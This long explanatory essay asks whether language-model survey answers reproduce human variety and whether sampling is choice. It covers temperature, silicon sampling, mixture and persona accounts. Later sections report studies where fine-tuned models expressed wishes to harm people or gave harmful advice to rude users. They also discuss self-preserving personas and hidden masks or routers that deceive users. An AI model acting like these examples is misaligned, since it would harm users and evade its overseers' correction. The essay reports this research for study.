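# Do language models answer with the free choice of people, and what does it mean for one to simulate a person?

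## How a language model produces an answer, and the three questions about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is, and by repeating this step it can produce an answer to a question, a letter or a piece of code. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train the models on the writing of very many people, and some social scientists now use them as stand-ins for people. These researchers ask a model the same survey question many times, or describe one person in the prompt and ask for that person's reply. Computer scientists, survey researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such answers vary as human answers do, and about whether anything in how a model produces them counts as choice.

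### Tokens, probabilities and training

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In English a token is usually a whole word, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. In their example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary. To compute the probabilities, a neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, turns the text so far into one score for every token. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

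To produce more than one token, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this for each new token. In the figure, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and if the program picks it, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. The chance that the continuation starts "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a longer answer is likewise the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

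Training sets the network's internal numbers, called parameters. In the main phase, pretraining, the program goes through existing text and at each position compares the network's probabilities with the token that the human writer put there. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.51 for a token with a probability of 0.6 and about 2.30 for one with a probability of 0.1. The training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. When many passages begin the same way but continue differently, the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the continuations. The argument that human text yields human variety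 starts from this result.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Most of the text for openly documented models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, with books and Wikipedia added. The people who wrote this text aren't a random sample, and the mix of voices differs from the population of any country a pollster might study. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it, and that the filters developers use to remove abusive text often discard harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English.

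### Base model and assistant

Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. In early work on OpenAI's GPT models, a model given the instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old continued with a similar instruction about the theory of gravity. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it produced an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road. Both are reasonable guesses at what might come next on a page, but neither does what the user wanted.

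A developer can make a base model somewhat helpful by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, so that a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention an early version from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training is more thorough and changes the model's parameters. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good replies. They then use pairs of replies in which a person or another model has preferred one, and raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Finally, they reward the model for correct results on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which also trains it to write out intermediate steps before the answer.

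After all this, the program still computes probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats. But the probabilities have changed, and with them the persona, the character in whose voice the model writes. A base model can continue a politician's speech or an angry forum post, while an assistant writes by default as one polite, well-informed character. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore give quite different probabilities for the answers to the same survey question.

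### Drawing an answer

Suppose a town is debating whether to ban cars from its high street, and someone puts the question to a model. Three answers are possible, each treated here as a single token for simplicity. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "no" and 0.1 to "not sure". Another step is needed to turn these probabilities into a reply.

The usual method is sampling, or drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution and a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number below 0.6 gives "yes", one from 0.6 to 0.9 gives "no", and anything higher gives "not sure". With those probabilities, 0.72 always gives "no", because the random number is the only source of chance and the rest is arithmetic.

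A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The squares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the random number 0.72 now produces "yes".

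| Temperature | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so minority answers never appear. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers seldom run models this way because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Plain sampling picks odd tokens too often, because the vocabulary contains so many of them, even though each is improbable. A common compromise is to set the temperature somewhat below 1. Another is to draw only from the few most likely tokens, which in the example could remove "not sure" altogether.

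Commercial services return varying text even at temperature zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Willison (2025) quotes the main cause the company identified, which is that the number of requests the servers process together varies with their load. This slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. The change is too small to matter when the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, but a long answer includes many near-ties, where it can change which candidate is chosen. Some developers have also removed control over temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as having no effect on Claude 4.7 Opus, so a researcher who studies that model through the service can't set it.

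So the same prompt can yield "yes" in the morning and "no" in the afternoon. If a neighbour did that, we would say that she had changed her mind, or that she had been free to answer either way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, grants that the model resembles her in this respect but argues that the resemblance is superficial. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the narrower point that when the input text is identical, the network's internal state and scores are identical too, and the runs first differ at the draw. The different answers are therefore no evidence of different hidden decisions beforehand. Setting the temperature to zero does not add a decision either, since it only applies a fixed rule to the scores. Variation in the answers is not enough to show that a model chooses.

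### The poll, the baker and her reasons

People who ask whether a model "answers like a human" may mean any of three things, and the high street example shows how much the three differ.

The population question asks whether the model's answers have the same spread as those of a group of people. If the town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 favour the ban, 300 oppose it and 100 are unsure, then asking the model 1,000 times at temperature 1 will give totals close to those. Researchers often measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In this example the distance is zero at temperature 1, 0.18 at temperature 0.5 and 0.40 at temperature zero. The network is the same in all three cases, so an answer to the population question always applies to a network together with a way of drawing from it. Simmons gives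 the example of a model that is asked to toss a coin and assigns heads a probability of 0.51 and tails 0.49. A program that always takes the most likely token will report heads every time, even though the model's probabilities are nearly fair.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a spread of opinion from a model, using 59 questions about economics from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. One is to have the model answer as a respondent many times and count the replies. The other is to ask it what percentage of people would give each answer. For one post-trained model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average distance from the human figures was 0.185 when it stated the percentages and 0.427 when it played the respondents. An assistant can evidently describe a spread of opinion fairly well without reproducing it in its replies. In what follows,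 the population question is about the replies themselves.

The individual question asks whether the model answers as one particular person would. Suppose Ruth Keller, who owns the bakery on the high street, is against the ban and would say so whenever asked. A model that matches the town perfectly answers "no" only 30 per cent of the time, so as a copy of Keller it is wrong 70 per cent of the time. If it draws one answer for each resident without any information about who they are, it will agree with the resident in 46 per cent of cases on average (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). A program that answers "yes" for everybody agrees in 60 per cent of cases, but it gets the spread of answers badly wrong. Without information about individuals, then, the best way to guess each person's answer reproduces the population badly.

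The obvious remedy is to give the model the missing information. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models received real individuals' answers to some survey questions and produced answers to others. The researchers then checked whether the simulated answers were related to each other as the human ones were, for instance whether people who score high on one measure also tend to score high on another. The simulated correlations tracked the human ones at about r = 0.70 to 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. That is a respectable result, but it measures accuracy about a population, not about each person in it. Suppose Keller and the florist next door gave the same answers to every earlier question, but she opposes the ban and he supports it. If a model swaps their views on the ban, every total and correlation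 stays the same, even though it is wrong about both people.

Suppose the remedy works completely. Given enough about Keller, the model says "no" to the ban and matches her on the next fifty questions. Asked why, it produces a paragraph about flour deliveries at five in the morning, which is just what she would say. The question of choice is whether the model has thereby chosen or understood anything, as she has. Keller said no because of her deliveries. The model produced its paragraph after its "no", with the "no" already in its input, and if an unlikely random draw had produced "yes", the paragraph would very likely have been about clean air. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates this with a guessing game. When a model says that the number it had in mind was 7, the statement doesn't show that any 7 was there before the question came. The paper uses the term "deferred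 commitment" for the mistake of treating such a later report as evidence of an earlier decision.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text affects the answer because each token becomes input for the next, so the charge that models invent their reasons afterwards doesn't apply in the same form. Keshet holds that this is still statistical selection and not the weighing of reasons. Others will ask what weighing reasons consists of, if not something like this.

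A person can also choose and understand her answers without those answers representing the town's opinion. Keller chooses and understands if anybody does, but if you asked her a thousand times, she would say "no" every time, so her answers would be useless as a poll of the town.

### Four positions

Much of the dispute arises because people use the same words to answer different questions. One group holds that text written by enough people contains enough human variety for a model to reproduce that variety. Grief-Albert and colleagues find that this premise underlies a line of simulation research that includes work by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and her co-authors. The premise is mainly an answer to the population question.

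On another view, the model plays characters without copying anyone, so the voice in a reply belongs to a persona in something like a story. Marks and colleagues defend a version of this view for assistants and credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas, the pseudonymous janus and Murray Shanahan. The view bears on all three questions, since their answers depend heavily on what a simulation must share with the thing it simulates.

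The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that handling symbols by rule is not understanding, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols defined only by other symbols could come to mean anything. Keshet applies both arguments to language models. They concern only understanding and choice, so a model could match every poll and every baker without refuting them.

The remaining position is that if the best way to explain a system is to treat it as choosing, then it does choose. The best-known source of this position is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Keshet replies that being able to predict a thing this way doesn't establish what it is. He also considers the compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything, and so don't think it depends on the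 random number in the sampling function.

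## The view that enough human text yields the variety of human answers

Pretraining penalizes a model least when it matches how often people continue a text in each way. The people who wrote the training text disagree about most things, so defenders of the view conclude that a base model trained on enough text will answer as a population does, with each opinion appearing as often as it does among people. The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than some readers draw.

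### What the training penalty rewards

In the town debating its high street, 60 per cent of residents answer "yes", 30 per cent "no" and 10 per cent "not sure". Suppose a partly trained model gives these answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Using base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 0.32 bits when a resident says "yes", 2.74 for "no" and 4.32 for "not sure". The average penalty, or loss, weighted by how often residents give each answer, is 1.45 bits.

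The loss splits exactly into two parts. If p stands for the residents' probabilities and q for the model's, then

loss = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

where Σ means adding up over the three answers. The term −Σ p log p is the entropy of the residents' answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and comes to 1.30 bits. The remaining term is the KL divergence from residents to model, here 0.15 bits. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, the entropy is a property of the data alone, while the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training can change q but not p. So the only way to lower the loss is to bring the model's probabilities closer to the residents'.

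The same holds at every token of a longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model that matches people at each token also matches the spread of their whole answers. If a model gave "not sure" a probability of zero, its loss would become infinite the first time a resident said it, so a model can't do well in pretraining by dropping minority opinions.

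### A loss that never reaches zero

A perfect model of the town still has a loss of 1.30 bits, because the residents differ and nothing in the question reveals who is answering. Developers find the same kind of limit when they enlarge models and training sets. The loss falls along a regular curve, and the formulas fitted to such curves, known as scaling laws, contain a constant that neither enlargement reduces. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking part as the KL divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives such a law from theory. In that law, the scarcer of model size and training data limits the shrinking part, and the constant is the entropy of the output given the input.

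A lower loss therefore means a better match to the spread, though guesses about individuals can be worse. The table compares three models of the town.

| Model's probabilities (yes / no / not sure) | KL divergence | Loss | Agreement with a random resident, when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0 bits | 1.30 bits | 46% |
| 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.15 bits | 1.45 bits | 53% |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.38 bits | 2.68 bits | 59% |

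The model with the highest loss agrees with residents most often, at a rate close to the 60 per cent that a program scores by always answering "yes".

The loss alone doesn't show how closely a model matches the variety of human answers. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that finding how much of the loss on a word is unavoidable requires asking people. The loss is also an average over the whole corpus, most of which is grammar, facts and routine phrasing. If one token in 10,000 expresses a view on some public question, an error of 0.15 bits on those tokens raises the average by 0.000015 bits. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still match people's opinions poorly, which only a comparison with human answers would reveal.

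### Many authors in one model

Text usually gives some clue about its author, and a model that uses the clue gets a lower average penalty. Suppose a fifth of the town's residents are shopkeepers, who answer "yes", "no" and "not sure" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, while everyone else answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities for the whole town are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the text reveals which group the author belongs to, the entropy drops from 1.30 to 1.16 bits. A model that ignores the clue has an avoidable loss of 0.14 bits.

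The clue can be a passing detail instead of a label. If 60 per cent of shopkeepers' posts mention early deliveries and 5 per cent of other people's do, such a mention raises the chance that the author keeps a shop from 20 to 75 per cent. The right probability for "no" is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.58. In general, the probability of an answer is the sum, over all possible speakers, of the probability that the speaker wrote the text so far times the probability that they would give that answer.

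A group at Brigham Young University gave the idea its usual name. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, define algorithmic fidelity as how accurately a model mirrors the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances found in human subgroups. Their core assumption is that a model contains many distributions and that a description in the prompt selects among them. They look for four kinds of evidence:

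- readers can't tell the model's answers from people's;
- readers can infer from an answer what background the prompt described;
- the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form and content;
- opinions, demographics and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, by giving it a first-person description of each real survey participant and having it respond in that person's place. In one study, GPT-3 listed four words describing Republicans or Democrats. Evaluators who didn't know the source judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists to be human. Another study used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 for 2012, compared with 0.404 among the respondents. The figures were 0.432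 and 0.477 for 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 for 2020. In the last study, the model received a person's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of items differed from the human figure by an average of −0.026, though errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

The voting result is weaker evidence of variety than it looks, because the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which nearly determine the vote of many Americans. When the researchers rounded each of GPT-3's probabilities to a definite vote, it matched the votes of 97 per cent of strong partisans in all three elections. For independents the figures were 59, 62 and 53 per cent. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. That is fair, but rounding also removes the information about how divided a group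 is. A perfect model would score about 50 per cent on an evenly divided group, as would a coin toss. The overall vote shares test the spread of votes more directly, and GPT-3's were off by between one and six percentage points.

These results also depend on the researcher's choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines the study of associations, looking at the choice of model, the temperature, the amount of demographic detail and the method of sampling the answer scale.

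### Base models as mixtures

Kang's (2026) Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, states the view in its most general form. He calls base models "Human–Language Mixture Models" and describes them as containing the voices of hundreds of millions of authors. He argues that with unlimited representative data and completed training, a model's probabilities approach those of human writers in the same context. He claims that the network's internal states behave as if they tracked the speaker, but not that the network explicitly computes which speaker is likely, or that pretraining copies the process by which people produce language. This claim concerns the population question and leaves open whether anything in the model chooses.

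Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) applied this idea under the name "persona mixture models" in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They took real conversations from five collections, removed one person's turn and had models write eight replacements. They compared seven base models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, with the post-trained versions of the same models. Their main measure, MAUVE, turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and compares the human set with the model's set. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable.

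On Reddit threads and two collections of chats with AI assistants, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97. Post-trained models scored lower, a narrowing studied in a separate literature. The base models' high scores are the best direct support for the view, but base models scored only 0.46 to 0.71 on two collections in which people book restaurants or plan trips. In the booking conversations, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.75, higher than its base model's 0.71. MAUVE also compares whole sets of replies, so the score would stay the same if someone shuffled a model's replies among the 1,024 Reddit threads and each answered the wrong thread.

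Entropy offers a second check. If a model matched people exactly, human text would be as predictable to it, on average, as its own. On Reddit, the figures in Kang's dissertation work out at about 3.4 bits per token for human replies and 4.1 bits for replies by the base version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, so the base model is somewhat too varied. One would expect this kind of error from a penalty that falls so heavily on omissions. In practice, the model occasionally writes a reply that no person would write in that place.

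Kang and colleagues try to remove such replies with a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidates and a post-trained model picks one unchanged. In the booking conversations, this brought sequences of conversational moves, such as requesting and then thanking, closer to the human pattern than any single model did. The MAUVE scores for those conversations were erratic, at 0.87 when Mistral's base model wrote the candidates and 0.40 when Qwen's did. Kang and colleagues say in their abstract that tandem models have the best diversity as well as accuracy, but on Reddit the effective number of distinct replies out of eight fell from 6.2 for Mistral's base model alone to 5.4 in tandem. Some loss is hard to avoid when the selector favours certain answers. If a base model draws two answers for the town and the selector picks "yes" whenever at least one of them is "yes", the share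 of "yes" rises from 60 to 84 per cent.

### People who write and people who don't

The argument yields human answers only if the people in the corpus answer as the population does. Kang himself says that the last step in his derivation assumes a representative corpus. But people choose what to publish, and many publish nothing. In particular, few people bother to post that they are not sure. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which defends the use of models in social research, adds that online text records what people say, which often differs from what they do.

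More scale doesn't remove this kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* considers models trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. Even with unlimited size and data, such a model's loss on the second collection would exceed that collection's entropy by the KL divergence between the two. Similarly, a model trained on the web and used to simulate a poll of a town would still err where web text differs from what the townspeople would say.

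Argyle and colleagues propose a partial remedy called silicon sampling. The researcher takes the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey and uses the model only to estimate how people of each background answer. Suppose shopkeepers are a fifth of the population but wrote half of the text about the high street. A model that reproduced the text would answer "no" with a probability of 0.45. Prompting it as a shopkeeper one time in five lowers this to 0.30, the true figure. The correction fails if the shopkeepers who write differ from those who don't. If those who write oppose the ban with a probability of 0.9, while the probability for shopkeepers as a whole is 0.7, silicon sampling gives 0.34, and further reweighting by occupation won't help.

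Kang and colleagues suggest dealing with the gap between words and deeds by asking about the past. People often fail to do what they say they will do, but their accounts of what they have just done are usually straightforward, so the researcher can set the story at a later time and ask the simulated person what happened. Anthis and colleagues would also train models further on data from social science experiments. That may well work, but if a model needs survey and laboratory data to answer like a population, then the text people happened to write was not enough.

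### Questions nobody has written about

A corpus is also finite. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) derives the expected loss for a learner that estimates frequencies by simple counting. With V possible answers and D observations, the loss exceeds the entropy by about (V − 1)/(2D), measured in natural logarithms. For three answers and 100 residents, the excess is 0.014 bits, which hardly matters. But the approximation holds only when D is large, and if nobody has written about letting delivery robots onto the high street, the learner has nothing to count.

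Defenders reply that models can combine patterns instead of counting each case separately. A network that has learned how shopkeepers write about cars, deliveries and council schemes can use all three patterns to respond to a new proposal. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* gives this reply some theoretical support, with a framework in which models become competent at combinations of skills that were not in their training data. The 2020 election is a modest practical example. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, yet its rounded votes matched those of 89 per cent of respondents. But the situation was only partly new, because party loyalty carried over from earlier elections. The model also overestimated Trump's share by six points.

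Models can misrepresent how traits combine even when each trait appears in the training text. Kang and colleagues observe that personality traits correlate more strongly in simulated people than in real people. They suggest that the corpus has plenty of text showing how a given sort of person writes, less in which such a person also describes their own character, and far less in which they describe two traits together. If so, the relationships between answers are the part of human variety that the training text covers least.

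Coverage of places is uneven too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages had almost no relation to the real ones until the prompt named the country. Naming it raised the typical correlation from −0.03 to 0.52, so the model reproduced some national differences but missed much of them. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), two ways of simulating a little-studied national population with GPT-5.4 both diverged meaningfully from the human sample. A defender can answer that GPT-5.4 is the wrong model to test because it is post-trained. That answer is consistent with the Reddit results, but it doesn't show that a base model would have got the country right. Anthis and colleagues list generalisation to new settings as an open problem, since most tests so far have used well-known surveys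 and well-studied populations.

### Contexts that fit many people

The mixture account works best when the context includes a lot of detail about the speaker, which it usually doesn't. "A 50-year-old woman who owns a bakery" fits thousands of people. Kang and colleagues accept this and conclude that a model makes no error if it continues the same short description twice and produces first a keen cyclist and then a woman who drives everywhere, because the description fits both. A researcher who wants one consistent person needs to add each new detail to the prompt before asking the next question.

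Majumdar measures how much a context determines the output by dividing the uncertainty that the input removes by the total uncertainty in the output. He proves that no model of any size can exceed this ratio. Knowing whether a resident keeps a shop removes 0.14 of the 1.30 bits of uncertainty, or 11 per cent. More facts in the prompt, such as Keller's delivery times, would remove some of the rest. Majumdar holds that, in tasks that depend on taste or judgement, what then remains uncertain has no fixed value that a prompt could supply. He treats this remainder as a limit on reliability, but for a pollster it is part of the variety that a model should reproduce.

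Defenders of this view propose giving the model more context. Anthis and colleagues recommend long interviews and a person's own messages and posts. Kang uses backstories, first-person life stories that a base model writes when given prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". He matches the stories to the demographics of real respondents and places one before each set of survey questions. On three Pew surveys, this brought the spread of answers closer to the human one than earlier ways of describing a respondent did. A backstory makes the simulated speaker more specific and consistent, but the speaker still isn't a particular person. Because the model writes the stories, they can also have the same gaps as its own mixture of authors, and matching them on age or income corrects only for differences in age or income.

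## The view that a model plays characters and copies nobody

The speaker in a backstory written by a base model has never existed. Someone who wants a copy of a particular person will see this as a defect. Other writers think language models simply produce characters, who need not correspond to anyone who wrote the training text. Whether such a character can stand in for people depends on which of their features it has to share, and the word "simulation" doesn't specify those features.

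### Storms, sums and diamonds

A storm can be simulated in different ways. A program that reports rain on random days, as often as the local records do, is a statistical stand-in that contains nothing about clouds. A stagehand who shakes a metal sheet plays a storm for an audience. A weather service's program models the process by calculating how pressure, heat and moisture change from minute to minute. Engineers who drive real water through wind in a test hall make a small duplicate of a storm.

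John Searle argued in 1980 that a program that simulates thinking does not thereby think, just as nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He also defended this view with his Chinese room argument. He is right about storms, but a program that simulates an abacus produces real sums, so it is still unsettled whether a program that simulates understanding or choosing really understands or chooses.

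The philosopher John Haugeland contrasted simulated diamonds with synthetic ones. A simulated diamond only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory, so being man-made doesn't make a thing fake. Daniel Dennett pointed out that origin sometimes does matter. A chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, but vodka is real whoever makes it.

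The four senses also differ for Ruth Keller, the baker who opposes the ban on cars. A model that answers "no" 30 per cent of the time is a stand-in for her town, which is all that pollsters need. A model told to speak as a baker who opposes the ban plays a character. A model of her inner process would go from early deliveries to "no" by the same steps she does, and a duplicate would be a second Keller.

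### The rule and the characters

The writer janus gave the character view its best-known form in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about models such as GPT-3. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes in the text the network produces. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so nobody attributes the failing student's ignorance to the laws. Similarly, a wrong answer in the voice of a careless pupil is weak evidence of what the same network would produce in the voice of a mathematician.

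janus thinks it is too narrow to say that the network imitates people and the prompt selects which one, because hardly any prompt that yields sensible text occurred in the training data. Since language is made of parts that combine, a hundred occupations, a hundred regions and a hundred temperaments give a million possible speakers, most of whom match no author in the corpus. On this account, training produces a general rule for how text continues, which applies to new characters as physics applies to new arrangements of matter.

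The character view differs here from the mixture account, in which the voices belong to human writers. A pollster may be able to use a model to answer for a sort of person who rarely posts anything, but nothing guarantees that real people of that sort would give the same answers. The training text includes novels, screenplays and jokes about bakers, and the traits of invented people tend to fit together more neatly than those of real people. That would be consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that traits are too strongly correlated in simulated people. They attribute this to gaps in the corpus, and the finding could have either explanation.

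The essay also holds that a model trained only to predict can simulate characters with any aims, as skilfully as its abilities allow. The network doesn't share those aims. It will continue a villain's plan and then his downfall, if such stories go that way. In the essay, janus also rejects the idea that the network is a player that only wants to play its parts well. Such a player should want to make its text easier to predict, or to avoid being switched off. Pretraining gives no reason to expect either, because the network's predictions then never affect what text it gets next.

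### Improvised parts

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots that developers make by prompting a base model with a description of a character and some sample dialogue. They compare the result to improvised theatre, because nothing fixes the part in advance. They call the set of characters that fit the conversation so far, each with some probability, a superposition.

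Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. As in the guessing game with the number 7, the chatbot hasn't picked anything beforehand and only keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones. Suppose that after several questions an umbrella and a kite both still fit. The user gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names the umbrella. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name the kite. Likewise, the conversation narrows down the character the chatbot plays but never fully determines it. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its object in hidden notes. Assistants that write out their reasoning first can do this, though the notes would have to be very long to settle a whole character.

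The role-play account applies words like "belief" to the character a model plays rather than to the network. A model trained before the end of 2022 that names France as the football world champions is playing a well-informed person of that time, who would believe it. It will give the same answer each time it is asked, whereas a model that is making something up will give different ones. A model playing a liar may be consistent with one listener but change its story for another who knows different facts, as a dishonest car dealer would.

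Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot has no authentic voice underneath its characters, and that it is "role-play all the way down". They don't find this reassuring, because a character that plays at self-preservation can do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account. They limit their account to base models, and say that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning. This caveat applies to nearly every model the public uses, since these have had such training.

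### One persona among many

Marks and colleagues, writing on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extend the account to these systems. Under their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, because predicting what someone will write requires some model of what that person believes and wants. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain what users see. On this view, each training example is evidence about a character, and training on a reply makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that reply to that request.

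This view helps explain some odd results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it then expressed a wish to harm people when the conversation had nothing to do with code. Somebody who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious, so the training strengthened a malicious character. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. This is good evidence for the view, because only what the code implied about its writer had changed. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin's replies.

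Marks and colleagues also point to remarks that nobody would have trained an assistant to make. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Further evidence comes from features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that researchers can isolate and amplify. One feature is active when a person in a document is sarcastic, and amplifying it makes the Assistant sarcastic. So the network uses some of the same machinery for the Assistant as for people in documents, though that machinery may not work the way sarcasm does in a person.

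The account is less convincing about behaviour that no human character would show. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent person and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if every inhuman reply counts as a poor portrayal, very little could count against the account. They do say that it would be challenged by text in the Assistant's voice that serves some purpose other than portraying the Assistant, as if a novelist used a character's lines to send coded messages.

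A later paper by researchers elsewhere, *Story Imprinting* (2026), reports results that, according to its abstract, may conflict with the persona selection model. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the figure for rude users was 0.9 per cent. A benign assistant might write such stories on request, so the training examples are not evidence that the Assistant is harmful, yet its behaviour changed. A defender of the account could answer that the Assistant took on habits mainly from characters who resembled it, helpful ones more than dismissive ones, which at least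 confirms that it draws on human characters. The account would still need to explain how a character's behaviour in a story carries over to the character who tells it.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the features active in a small Google model when it answered as itself, when it played a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, and when it wrote a story. Features tied to the Assistant stayed partly active during role play, but in the middle and later layers they were absent from stories. This result rests on only five features in the middle layer and two in the late one, though Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on a second small model. If it holds for larger models, an assistant told to answer as Keller is the Assistant playing Keller, and a researcher who asks for a story about her could get a different character. *The Assistant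 as a Privileged Persona* (2026) makes the related point that models are much more likely to produce some characters than others, and that some post-trained models can recognise their own text out of context while base models can't.

### What might stand behind the Assistant

Even if the persona selection model is right about the Assistant, there could be something else in the system with aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several pictures of what it might be:

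- a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off;
- an operating system, which runs the Assistant neutrally, so that any aims belong to the Assistant alone;
- a router, a simple mechanism that picks which persona to show;
- an actor, a second humanlike persona who plays the Assistant and may distort the part;
- an author or a narrative, whose plot may take the Assistant somewhere it never planned to go.

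The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn a router that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and then the system would deceive the user although no character in it is lying.

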